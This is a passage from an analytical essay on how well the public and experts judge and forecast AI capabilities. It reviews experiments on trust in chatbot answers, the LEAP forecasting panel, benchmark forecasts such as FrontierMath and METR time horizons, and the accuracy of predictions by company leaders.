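Experiments provide better evidence than these surveys because the researcher knows exactly what the AI did. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people conclude about a model from a single answer. Participants first saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and ranged from law and medicine to logic puzzles.

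For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. To find more pairs that changed people's estimates, the team trained BERT, a small language model, on the early replies and used its predictions to choose later pairs. The final collection contained 18,972 judgments.

People generalised in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed most people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly distinguished them 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model's first answer was correct was right 60% of the time. Mistakes also had more influence than successes. BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise an estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. One participant explained their reasoning by writing, "This question is just math, it should know".

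That sort of reasoning often failed. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle, but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT as a stand-in for human beliefs and compared eight models. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, was higher if people would expect it to succeed where it did and fail where it did. When trusting a wrong answer and doubting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, which would suit a user who relies on AI only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored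 0.392. The team concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

This reversal is the study's best-known result, but it is small. With such a heavy penalty, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the answers the model gets wrong. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 therefore means people would be only a percentage point or two more confident in GPT-4's mistakes than in Alpaca's. The score also adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's failures were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models.

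A smaller test in the same study compared predictions about AI with predictions about people. The participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which, so they couldn't have applied different rules to the two groups. Their predictions still matched the humans' results better, probably because ordinary rules for judging competence suit people better than language models. The test covered only high school chemistry and one kind of logic puzzle, and the human answers came from just 15 people.

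### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users have to decide whether to believe a chatbot's answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also measured whether the models contained better information about their own errors than the participants had.

For each multiple-choice question, the researchers recorded the probability that the language model assigned to the option it chose, and treated this as the model's confidence. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities, and participants saw only the question, the answer and an explanation. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' probabilities and about 0.6 for the participants, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' explanations left out much of the information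 in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

Participants also thought the answers to the multiple-choice questions were more accurate than they were. Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The team included more doubtful cases than a random sample would contain, in order to cover every level of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the set right. Someone with a fair impression of GPT-3.5 from everyday use could therefore have looked overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions is a harder way to explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on how many answers were right overall.

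In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Participants relied on these cues. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy.

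However, this didn't help participants with their own answers. They chose the same option as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person knows a better one or can look it up.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without making them better at judging those answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that a fluent explanation may leave readers feeling that they understand the subject themselves. This is plausible, but the Steyvers experiment can't confirm it because it measured people's confidence in the AI's answers, not in their own understanding.

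*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows that people may not learn from a run of mistakes either. When participants never found out which answers were correct, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them just as often as one that had been right four times. Human advisers who were always helpful also persuaded people less often than an AI that was helpful only some of the time, perhaps because the humans didn't know much about the positions they had to argue for.

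### Overestimating and underestimating AI at once

In the Wisconsin survey, three quarters of Americans knew that a definite answer from AI might be wrong. But knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't mean people can recognise them, and Steyvers's participants could hardly tell which answers were wrong.

Believing a particular answer is also different from believing that AI is capable in general. A lawyer may accept a court case that a chatbot invented, yet insist that no AI could complete an hour of programming work by itself. She overestimates the chatbot's reliability on her question and underestimates what the best models can do on other tasks.

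*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Less trusting participants did worse when it was right because they sometimes rejected good answers. Whether general trust helps or hurts accuracy therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* found that people also overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks. It compared predictions with results for 24 tasks, each of which people could finish alone in under five minutes. One group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI. The researchers randomly assigned another group to do tasks either alone or with AI.

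It is harder to show that people underestimate the best systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, concludes that AI has passed human experts on a wide range of well-defined tasks whose results can be checked, but that people still have an advantage in areas such as reliability over long tasks. Showing that the public underrates AI on the well-defined tasks would require asking people about them, which none of the surveys above did.

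An experiment with a much simpler tool does suggest that people can undervalue reliable AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. If the tool worked as well for them as in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents to those who had seen nine successes, who bid 27 cents on average, and 25 cents to those who had seen five, who bid 21 cents. People therefore underbid by much more when the tool was reliable, though some of this may be caution, or doubt about their own ability to write instructions for the tool.

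### Old models, free versions and unused agents

The most popular explanation for why people underestimate AI is that many have never used a strong model. In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy described a widening gap between two groups. One group tried free ChatGPT in the past year and still laughs at the chatbot's mistakes. The other pays for the best coding agents and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. People in this second group take AI progress much more seriously because they have watched AI finish jobs that would normally take days or weeks.

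Karpathy doesn't think a subscription alone would close the gap. Someone who pays for the best model but uses it to search, write or get advice will have seen much less improvement than a programmer. He gives two reasons. Developers can automatically check whether code works, which makes it easier to train models on programming than on writing. Business customers also pay more for programming, so AI companies put more effort into it.

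His evidence was what he saw people posting online. Usage figures support what he said about access. In July 2026, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* reported that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in 18. Even fewer people use agents that write code. Among US adults, the most common use of chatbots is looking up information.

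These figures show that few people see the strongest systems at work, but they don't measure what everyone else believes about those systems. Someone who has never run a coding agent may still know what one can do from reading about it. Comparing free and paying users wouldn't show whether using stronger systems changes beliefs, because people who already think AI is capable are more likely to pay for it. A better test would be to give a random sample of free users a paid agent for a month, then ask them and the other free users the same factual questions.

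The claim that old impressions last has some experimental support. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who saw a system's weaknesses at the start went on to underestimate it. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 could similarly underestimate the models of 2026, but the research doesn't cover people judging a new product by an old one.

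### Uneven capability

Even people with access to the best model have to work out where it is reliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains in theory why a model with a high average score can still be hard to use productively. The model's value depends on using it for the tasks it does well and avoiding those it does badly, which is difficult if users can't tell them apart in advance.

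Some data also show that people expect AI's abilities to be more even than they are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, and continued to do so after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. Someone who reasons this way will overrate AI after seeing it do something impressive and underrate it after seeing it fail at something simple. Uneven capability can therefore explain errors in both directions, whereas people's use of old or free versions mainly explains underestimation.

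### Judging a machine like a person

People may expect an AI that does well at one task to do well at others because this is often true of humans. This explanation has the most experimental support. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its chance of success was unrelated to a problem's difficulty for people.

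Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans. For every percentage point by which a problem was harder for humans, they lowered their estimate of another person's success by 0.65 points and of ChatGPT's by 0.32. They seem to have realised that ChatGPT was different from a person, but corrected only about halfway. As a result, they were too optimistic about ChatGPT on easy problems relative to hard ones. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

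The next experiment tested whether practice would fix this. Participants assigned each of 60 problems to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% right on both the easy and the hard set, while humans got 78% right on the easy set and 23% on the hard set. The best strategy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

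After 60 rounds, only 55% of participants chose that strategy if the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 73% if the same AI was presented as a "black box" without human features. This was mainly because more people gave the humanlike AI every problem (34%, compared with 15% for the black box). This mistake didn't reduce accuracy much. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, using only the AI would get 66% right, compared with 72% for the best strategy and about 50% for using only humans.

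Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expectant parents some of its useless answers. One group saw mistakes a person might make, such as replying to a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install one. The other group saw answers that were just as useless but stranger, such as replying with advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, and a strange mistake was no better evidence against it than an ordinary one.

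Anthis and colleagues expected to find the same pattern with their diagram tool, but mostly didn't. People bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Their expectations of how useful AI would be did fall somewhat more after failures on simple diagrams. The result may be weaker because participants saw ten attempts in order of difficulty, then a summary of the error rate, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux's participants updated their beliefs about ChatGPT after a single example. People may judge AI by how hard a task is for humans mainly when they have little other evidence.

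People also expect AI to behave like humans when choosing between options that have no correct answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia paid people to predict how GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, waiting and sharing money. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what humans chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Predictions also varied with people's own choices, so a cautious person tended to expect a cautious AI. The experiment tested how well people can predict AI's choices rather than whether they know what it can do.

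### Media stories

The evidence that the media mislead people about AI is mostly observational. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) warns that unbalanced portrayals of what language models can do may lead to hype, but doesn't measure how those portrayals affected anyone's beliefs. Media stories could also push people towards opposite errors, since they portray AI both as a force that will soon change everything and as a product that doesn't work.

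Some news stories describe AI in humanlike language, but *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* gives little reason to think that this wording matters much. On one measure, average ratings for a language model fell by 0.29 points with humanlike wording and 0.41 without it. For a recommendation system, they fell by 0.75 and 0.69, so the type of AI made more difference than the wording. However, an experiment like this can't reproduce the effect of following the news for years. To measure that, researchers would need to ask the same people about specific capabilities repeatedly and record what they read and watched in between.

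### Who is better informed, and whether practice helps

Much of what we know about differences between groups concerns awareness and attitudes. The Annenberg surveys show how little these have to do with each other:

| Group | Had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI (summer 2026) | Expected AI's impact on the US to be negative (summer 2026) | Expected a positive impact on medical research (spring 2026) |
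|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't use AI in the past month | 26% | 54% | 31% |
| Used it once to a few times | 33% | 40% | 52% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 65% | 29% | 72% |
| Aged 18–29 | 57% | 47% | 43% |
| Aged 65 and over | 28% | 30% | 63% |
| Democrats | 48% | 41% | 57% |
| Republicans | 36% | 36% | 57% |

Frequent users of AI have heard more about it than non-users and are more hopeful. Young adults have also heard more than people over 65, but they are less hopeful. Awareness and optimism therefore shouldn't be treated as signs of accurate beliefs. Democrats and Republicans were equally hopeful about AI in medical research, but more Democrats (66%) than Republicans (50%) expected it to be bad for jobs.

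Education made almost no difference to how risky people thought AI was for society. In the Wisconsin survey, 48% of people with a college degree put the risk in the top two of five categories, as did 48% of those with no more than a high school education. Eom and colleagues didn't publish a breakdown by group for the statements about AI's mistakes, which would have been more informative. In the Searchlight data, which include factual answers, Mishra found that the share who knew what chatbots do was fairly steady across groups, but 86% of people got that question right, which left little room for large differences.

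There is only weak evidence that using AI makes people's beliefs about it more accurate. In the Searchlight survey, regular users knew no more than others about what a chatbot does when it responds. He et al. found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who said they were more familiar with chatbots did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Those with higher chatbot literacy did better, so knowledge about chatbots may help even if familiarity with them doesn't.

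People's views of their own ability also matter. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment with 249 participants in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Overconfident experts could underrate AI even if they use it every day.

Practice seems more likely to help if people find out whether the AI was right. Participants who never learned the correct answers kept trusting a model that was always wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants learned the result of every choice, and most found the best strategy, though many still hadn't after 60 rounds. Differences in feedback might also contribute to the gap Karpathy describes. Programmers can run the code and often find out within minutes whether it works, while someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law may never learn that the answer was wrong. If feedback does contribute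 to the gap, programmers should be better than other frequent users at predicting what AI will get right, at least for code.

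## How well people predict AI progress

Researchers can't score a forecast until its date arrives, so evidence on how well people predict AI progress has to come from surveys that began some time ago. The most useful one that includes ordinary people is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. Its researchers send the same participants five or six new questions about once a month.

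### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) has three groups of participants. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The 60 superforecasters have outstanding records from earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

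The public group isn't a random sample of Americans. The institute invited about 2,600 people who had worked hard on its earlier studies through CloudResearch Connect, a platform for paid online research. Too few Republicans over 50 and too few people whose education had ended with high school replied, so it recruited more of both. Weighting made the group match the US population in age, gender, race, income, education and party, but its members still weren't ordinary survey respondents. They typically spent 29 minutes on each survey, compared with the 10 to 15 minutes Pew aims for, in return for $8 and the chance of a prize for accuracy.

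The survey also gave participants background information on each question, rules for deciding the outcome and, where possible, past figures. Before forecasting scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, they read that the best model had solved 19% of the problems in April 2025. The public forecasts therefore show what unusually diligent people predict after a short briefing, and people who answer an ordinary poll without one may do worse.

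Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts where it was clear which answers implied faster progress. The public predicted slower progress in 71% and faster progress in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The two groups' predictions still overlapped a great deal. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time.

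Careless answers could explain the public's lower forecasts. The researchers tested this by comparing forecasts with accuracy scores that some public participants had earned in earlier studies. If carelessness lowered the forecasts, people with poor scores should have predicted less progress. The correlations were all weak, between −0.2 and 0.27. On drug discovery, self-driving taxis, electricity use and unsolved mathematics problems, the less accurate people tended to predict faster progress, so removing them would slightly widen the gap with the experts. The opposite was true for investment and AI companions. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation for the gap on this panel. The test can't show how much carelessness matters in ordinary polls, because the institute had chosen these people for their diligence.

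### Forecasts of a mathematics benchmark

In the first LEAP survey, the median member of the public expected the best AI score on FrontierMath to reach 50% by the end of 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. Only 6% of the public and 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

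| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2030 | Error in percentage points | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 50% | −44 | −2.75 |
| Experts | 75% | −19 | −1.65 |

These errors can only grow, because the question is about the highest score achieved by the deadline. The experts' error was less than half the public's in percentage points, but three fifths of the public's in log odds. The best model failed on 6% of the problems. The median expert had expected about four times as many failures, and the median member of the public about eight times as many.

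The comparison is fair only if the forecasts and the result cover the same problems. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and the LEAP question covers only Tiers 1 to 3, which range from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. Todd compares the 94% with forecasts for that question, so the 94% should also be for Tiers 1 to 3.

A score from September almost certainly comes from a corrected set of problems, but the LEAP rules specify the original set. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, the group corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

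This barely changes the assessment of the public's forecast. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 50% on the original, uncorrected problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so a model reached the public's forecast for 2030 more than four years early. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to most of its problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

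The experts' error is less certain. They were presumably predicting how well AI would do mathematics rather than how many mistakes the benchmark contained. On that reading, their forecast of 75% underestimated AI, though part of the rise from 50% to 94% came from correcting the problems. But if all 128 faulty problems among the original 300 caused correct answers to be marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57% on the original set, and the institute could find that the experts had overestimated that score.

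### Close for 2026, years apart after that

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of LEAP from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. At the start of the survey, the record was 1.5 hours. Another question asked when a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the medians, from which we can calculate how fast each group expected the horizon to double:

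| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Implied doubling time during 2026 | 8 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Year in which it reaches eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 7 to 8 years | 2.4 to 3.2 years | 10 to 20 months |

At the pace each group expected for 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. All three groups therefore seem to have expected progress to slow, and the public expected it to almost stop. The medians come from two separate questions, so few individuals may have held exactly these pairs of beliefs, but that can't explain a ten-year gap.

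The groups probably agreed about 2026 because they had seen the current record and were forecasting only eight months ahead. Anyone who started from 1.5 hours and allowed for one doubling would have said three hours. Ten-year forecasts depend much more on what people think drives progress. In the first LEAP survey, experts who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath often argued that the fastest progress was already over. The public may hold a vaguer version of this view.

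The question format may also have contributed, because one question asked for a number of hours and the other for a year. Someone who doesn't know how fast time horizons grow may name a year that feels distant. The institute could test this by asking half of the public for the time horizon at the end of 2030 and the other half for the year it will reach eight hours.

The public also revised its views less than the other groups. In the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, participants rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity. The average rating rose by 0.39 among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

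On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This already met the public's forecast for December and nearly met those of the other two groups. METR's latest results, which Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November, include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, and METR's earlier plot had shown task lengths doubling every four months.

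If the horizon doubles every four or five months, it would rise from 3 hours 6 minutes in May to eight hours between October and December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests that even the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 was too late.

Uncertainty in the time horizons matters for the short-run forecasts but hardly affects the long-run ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human working times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. We therefore can't tell whether 3 or 3.5 hours was the better forecast. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, though, which at the recent pace would move the date for eight-hour tasks by five or six months.

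### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His main examples are:

| Outcome | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
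| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
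| Large effects on GDP or employment by now | Most forecasters: no | No |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark would be followed by a rise from 10% to 12%, when 10% to 20% would have been closer. In log odds, the steps from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are about the same size, at 0.7 and 0.8, while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

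Cotra made a similar adjustment in January 2026. The old trend implied a 50% time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. The record at the time was about five hours. When METR estimated 12 hours for the next model a few weeks later, she decided her forecast was much too low.

The result for work is weaker evidence of underestimation than it looks. The LEAP survey told participants that AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, but a later version of the same research put the figure for November 2024 at around 4%. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, AI's share grew by about 40%, while forecasters expected it to double. In that case, they overestimated the growth, and their forecast of the share was too low because the survey gave them a starting figure that was too low.

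Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. People underestimated what AI models can do, but this didn't lead them to underestimate these economic effects. Adoption takes time, so a forecaster who underestimates both the models' abilities and the delay in using them can still be right about jobs. However, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most people expected.

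### Company leaders' predictions

Todd's rule of thumb is that things company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18. In the best-known miss, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that this hadn't happened by September 2025, which fits the rule's minimum of six months. Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. AI could write 90% of the code at a company like Anthropic long before it did so across the software industry.

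In December 2024, Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In September 2025 the best models still misread most clock faces, so his prediction failed on any definition of intelligence that includes everyday skills like this. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 still has a year left.

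*AI 2027*, a scenario by independent forecasters that describes an unusually rapid takeoff, has also held up better than many critics expected. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026 was too low, since Anthropic's was about $65 billion at that time.

Todd's judgment that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic is hard to check. Leaders make many public statements, usually without probabilities or rules for deciding whether they came true, so the result depends on which statements someone collects. People who always expect rapid progress will also look accurate after a period of rapid progress. The leaders' most important predictions, of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, mostly can't be checked yet. On the best current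 evidence, their short-run forecasts of capabilities were more accurate than the typical expert's, but this doesn't show that their long-run forecasts will be too.

### The mathematics that few expected

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

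In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how fluids flow. Todd reports that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The typical researcher had expected such results to take almost 30 years, but they took less than two.

The LEAP experts did better in 2025, although their question was easier because substantial help from AI also counted. The median expert gave a 60% chance of success by 2040, for a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, which scores worse than 0.49, and another quarter gave more than 81%, which scores better than 0.04. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which scores 0.86. His score isn't directly comparable with the experts' because his deadline was 13 years earlier, which made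 a low probability more reasonable.

In mathematics, having new ideas turned out to be only a little harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. Todd had reasonably thought it might be much harder, and many people outside the field probably still think so. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast isn't enough to show that Schmidt is a reliable forecaster.

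### Were forecasters really too slow?

A review of forecasts for 2025 gives a milder picture than Todd's. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress over that year. For the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the results were:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | +0.55 |
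| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | −0.57 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | −1.03 |

The median forecast was also close on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research. It was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Forecasters did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in yearly revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

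These people were far from typical. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's posts on X or its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts also covered only one year. Epoch's review suggests that people who follow AI closely can predict benchmark scores a year ahead fairly well, at least in a year without a sudden jump like the one in mathematics in 2026. This is evidence against the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI, but it doesn't show that the public was accurate.

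Evidence from earlier periods is mixed too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on several tests of language models, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in another tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and the number of publications. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted 32 milestones, and judged six years later that their timing had been "just right". Forecasters have thus repeatedly, though not always, underestimated benchmark progress, and one who now doubled every estimate could easily overshoot if progress slowed.

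Todd's scorecard also contains less independent evidence than its number of rows suggests, because better models raise mathematics and programming scores, lengthen time horizons and bring in revenue all at once. If forecasters failed to foresee that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, this one mistake would make most of their predictions too low, and a larger panel wouldn't fix that.

The choice of outcomes also matters. Forecasters and researchers prefer benchmarks because benchmarks give clear answers, and AI improves fastest on tasks with clear answers. METR's November results also include tasks that require judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

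Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar objection using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google. By that estimate, a benchmark horizon of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of OpenAI's work. A member of the public who said 2037 may have been picturing an ordinary job, for which that date is less obviously wrong. But the LEAP question was about software tasks on METR's benchmark, for which 2037 is almost certainly too late.

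In one LEAP survey question, members of the public and experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 26% among the public and 23% among experts. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chance of rapid progress, but the institute changed its wording after critics pointed out the mistake. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The answers therefore can't be scored as forecasts of AI progress or used as evidence that the public is more optimistic than the experts.

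## Whether capabilities matter more than developers' motives

The leaders of AI companies have predicted near-term progress better than most forecasters, but most Americans don't trust their companies. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. The survey also found that 67% doubted that the US government would regulate AI effectively.

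A journalist or teacher who has five minutes of someone's attention therefore has to choose what to explain first. One option is what AI can do. The other is developer motives, meaning what AI companies and their leaders intend, including whether their public claims serve sales, fundraising or honest warning. The case for starting with capabilities consists of four claims:

1. Capabilities limit how much good or harm AI can do, whatever its developers intend.
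2. Outsiders can check claims about capabilities, but they can't check motives.
3. People who judge motives first dismiss true claims as marketing.
4. People with accurate beliefs about capabilities make better decisions.

The argument here is a reconstruction, since no one seems to have published it in full. The closest piece is Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, where the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argues that suspicion of AI companies is no reason to dismiss their technology.

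### The scale of benefit and harm

Software that can't find security flaws won't help a hospital repair its network or a criminal break into it, whatever the software's developer intended. In this sense, capabilities limit the effects AI can have, and people's intentions influence which of those effects occur.

Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, object that how people use AI matters more than whether it works as advertised. Their best example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose posts conflict with American foreign policy. The software will flag some of the wrong people, but if the government wants more deportations and wants foreigners to keep quiet, those mistakes serve its purpose too. They also argue that an employer can use AI to hold down wages even if the AI does the job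 somewhat worse than a person, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market from better furniture. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, also says its case stands "whether or not the technology even works well".

These examples show that accuracy isn't always the capability that matters. The visa programme still needs software that can read an enormous number of posts cheaply, and the employer needs AI whose work is good enough to sell at a lower price. Both dangers depend on what AI can do, so someone who thought AI was useless would foresee neither.

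The visa example also concerns the motives of a government that uses AI, which may differ from those of the company that built it. A capability's effects do depend on who uses it, but often the user isn't the developer, so it makes sense to explain what AI can do and then who is using it for what. The developer's intentions matter most when the company decides who gets access. In April 2026, for example, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that one company considered its latest model too powerful to release to the public.

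### What outsiders can check

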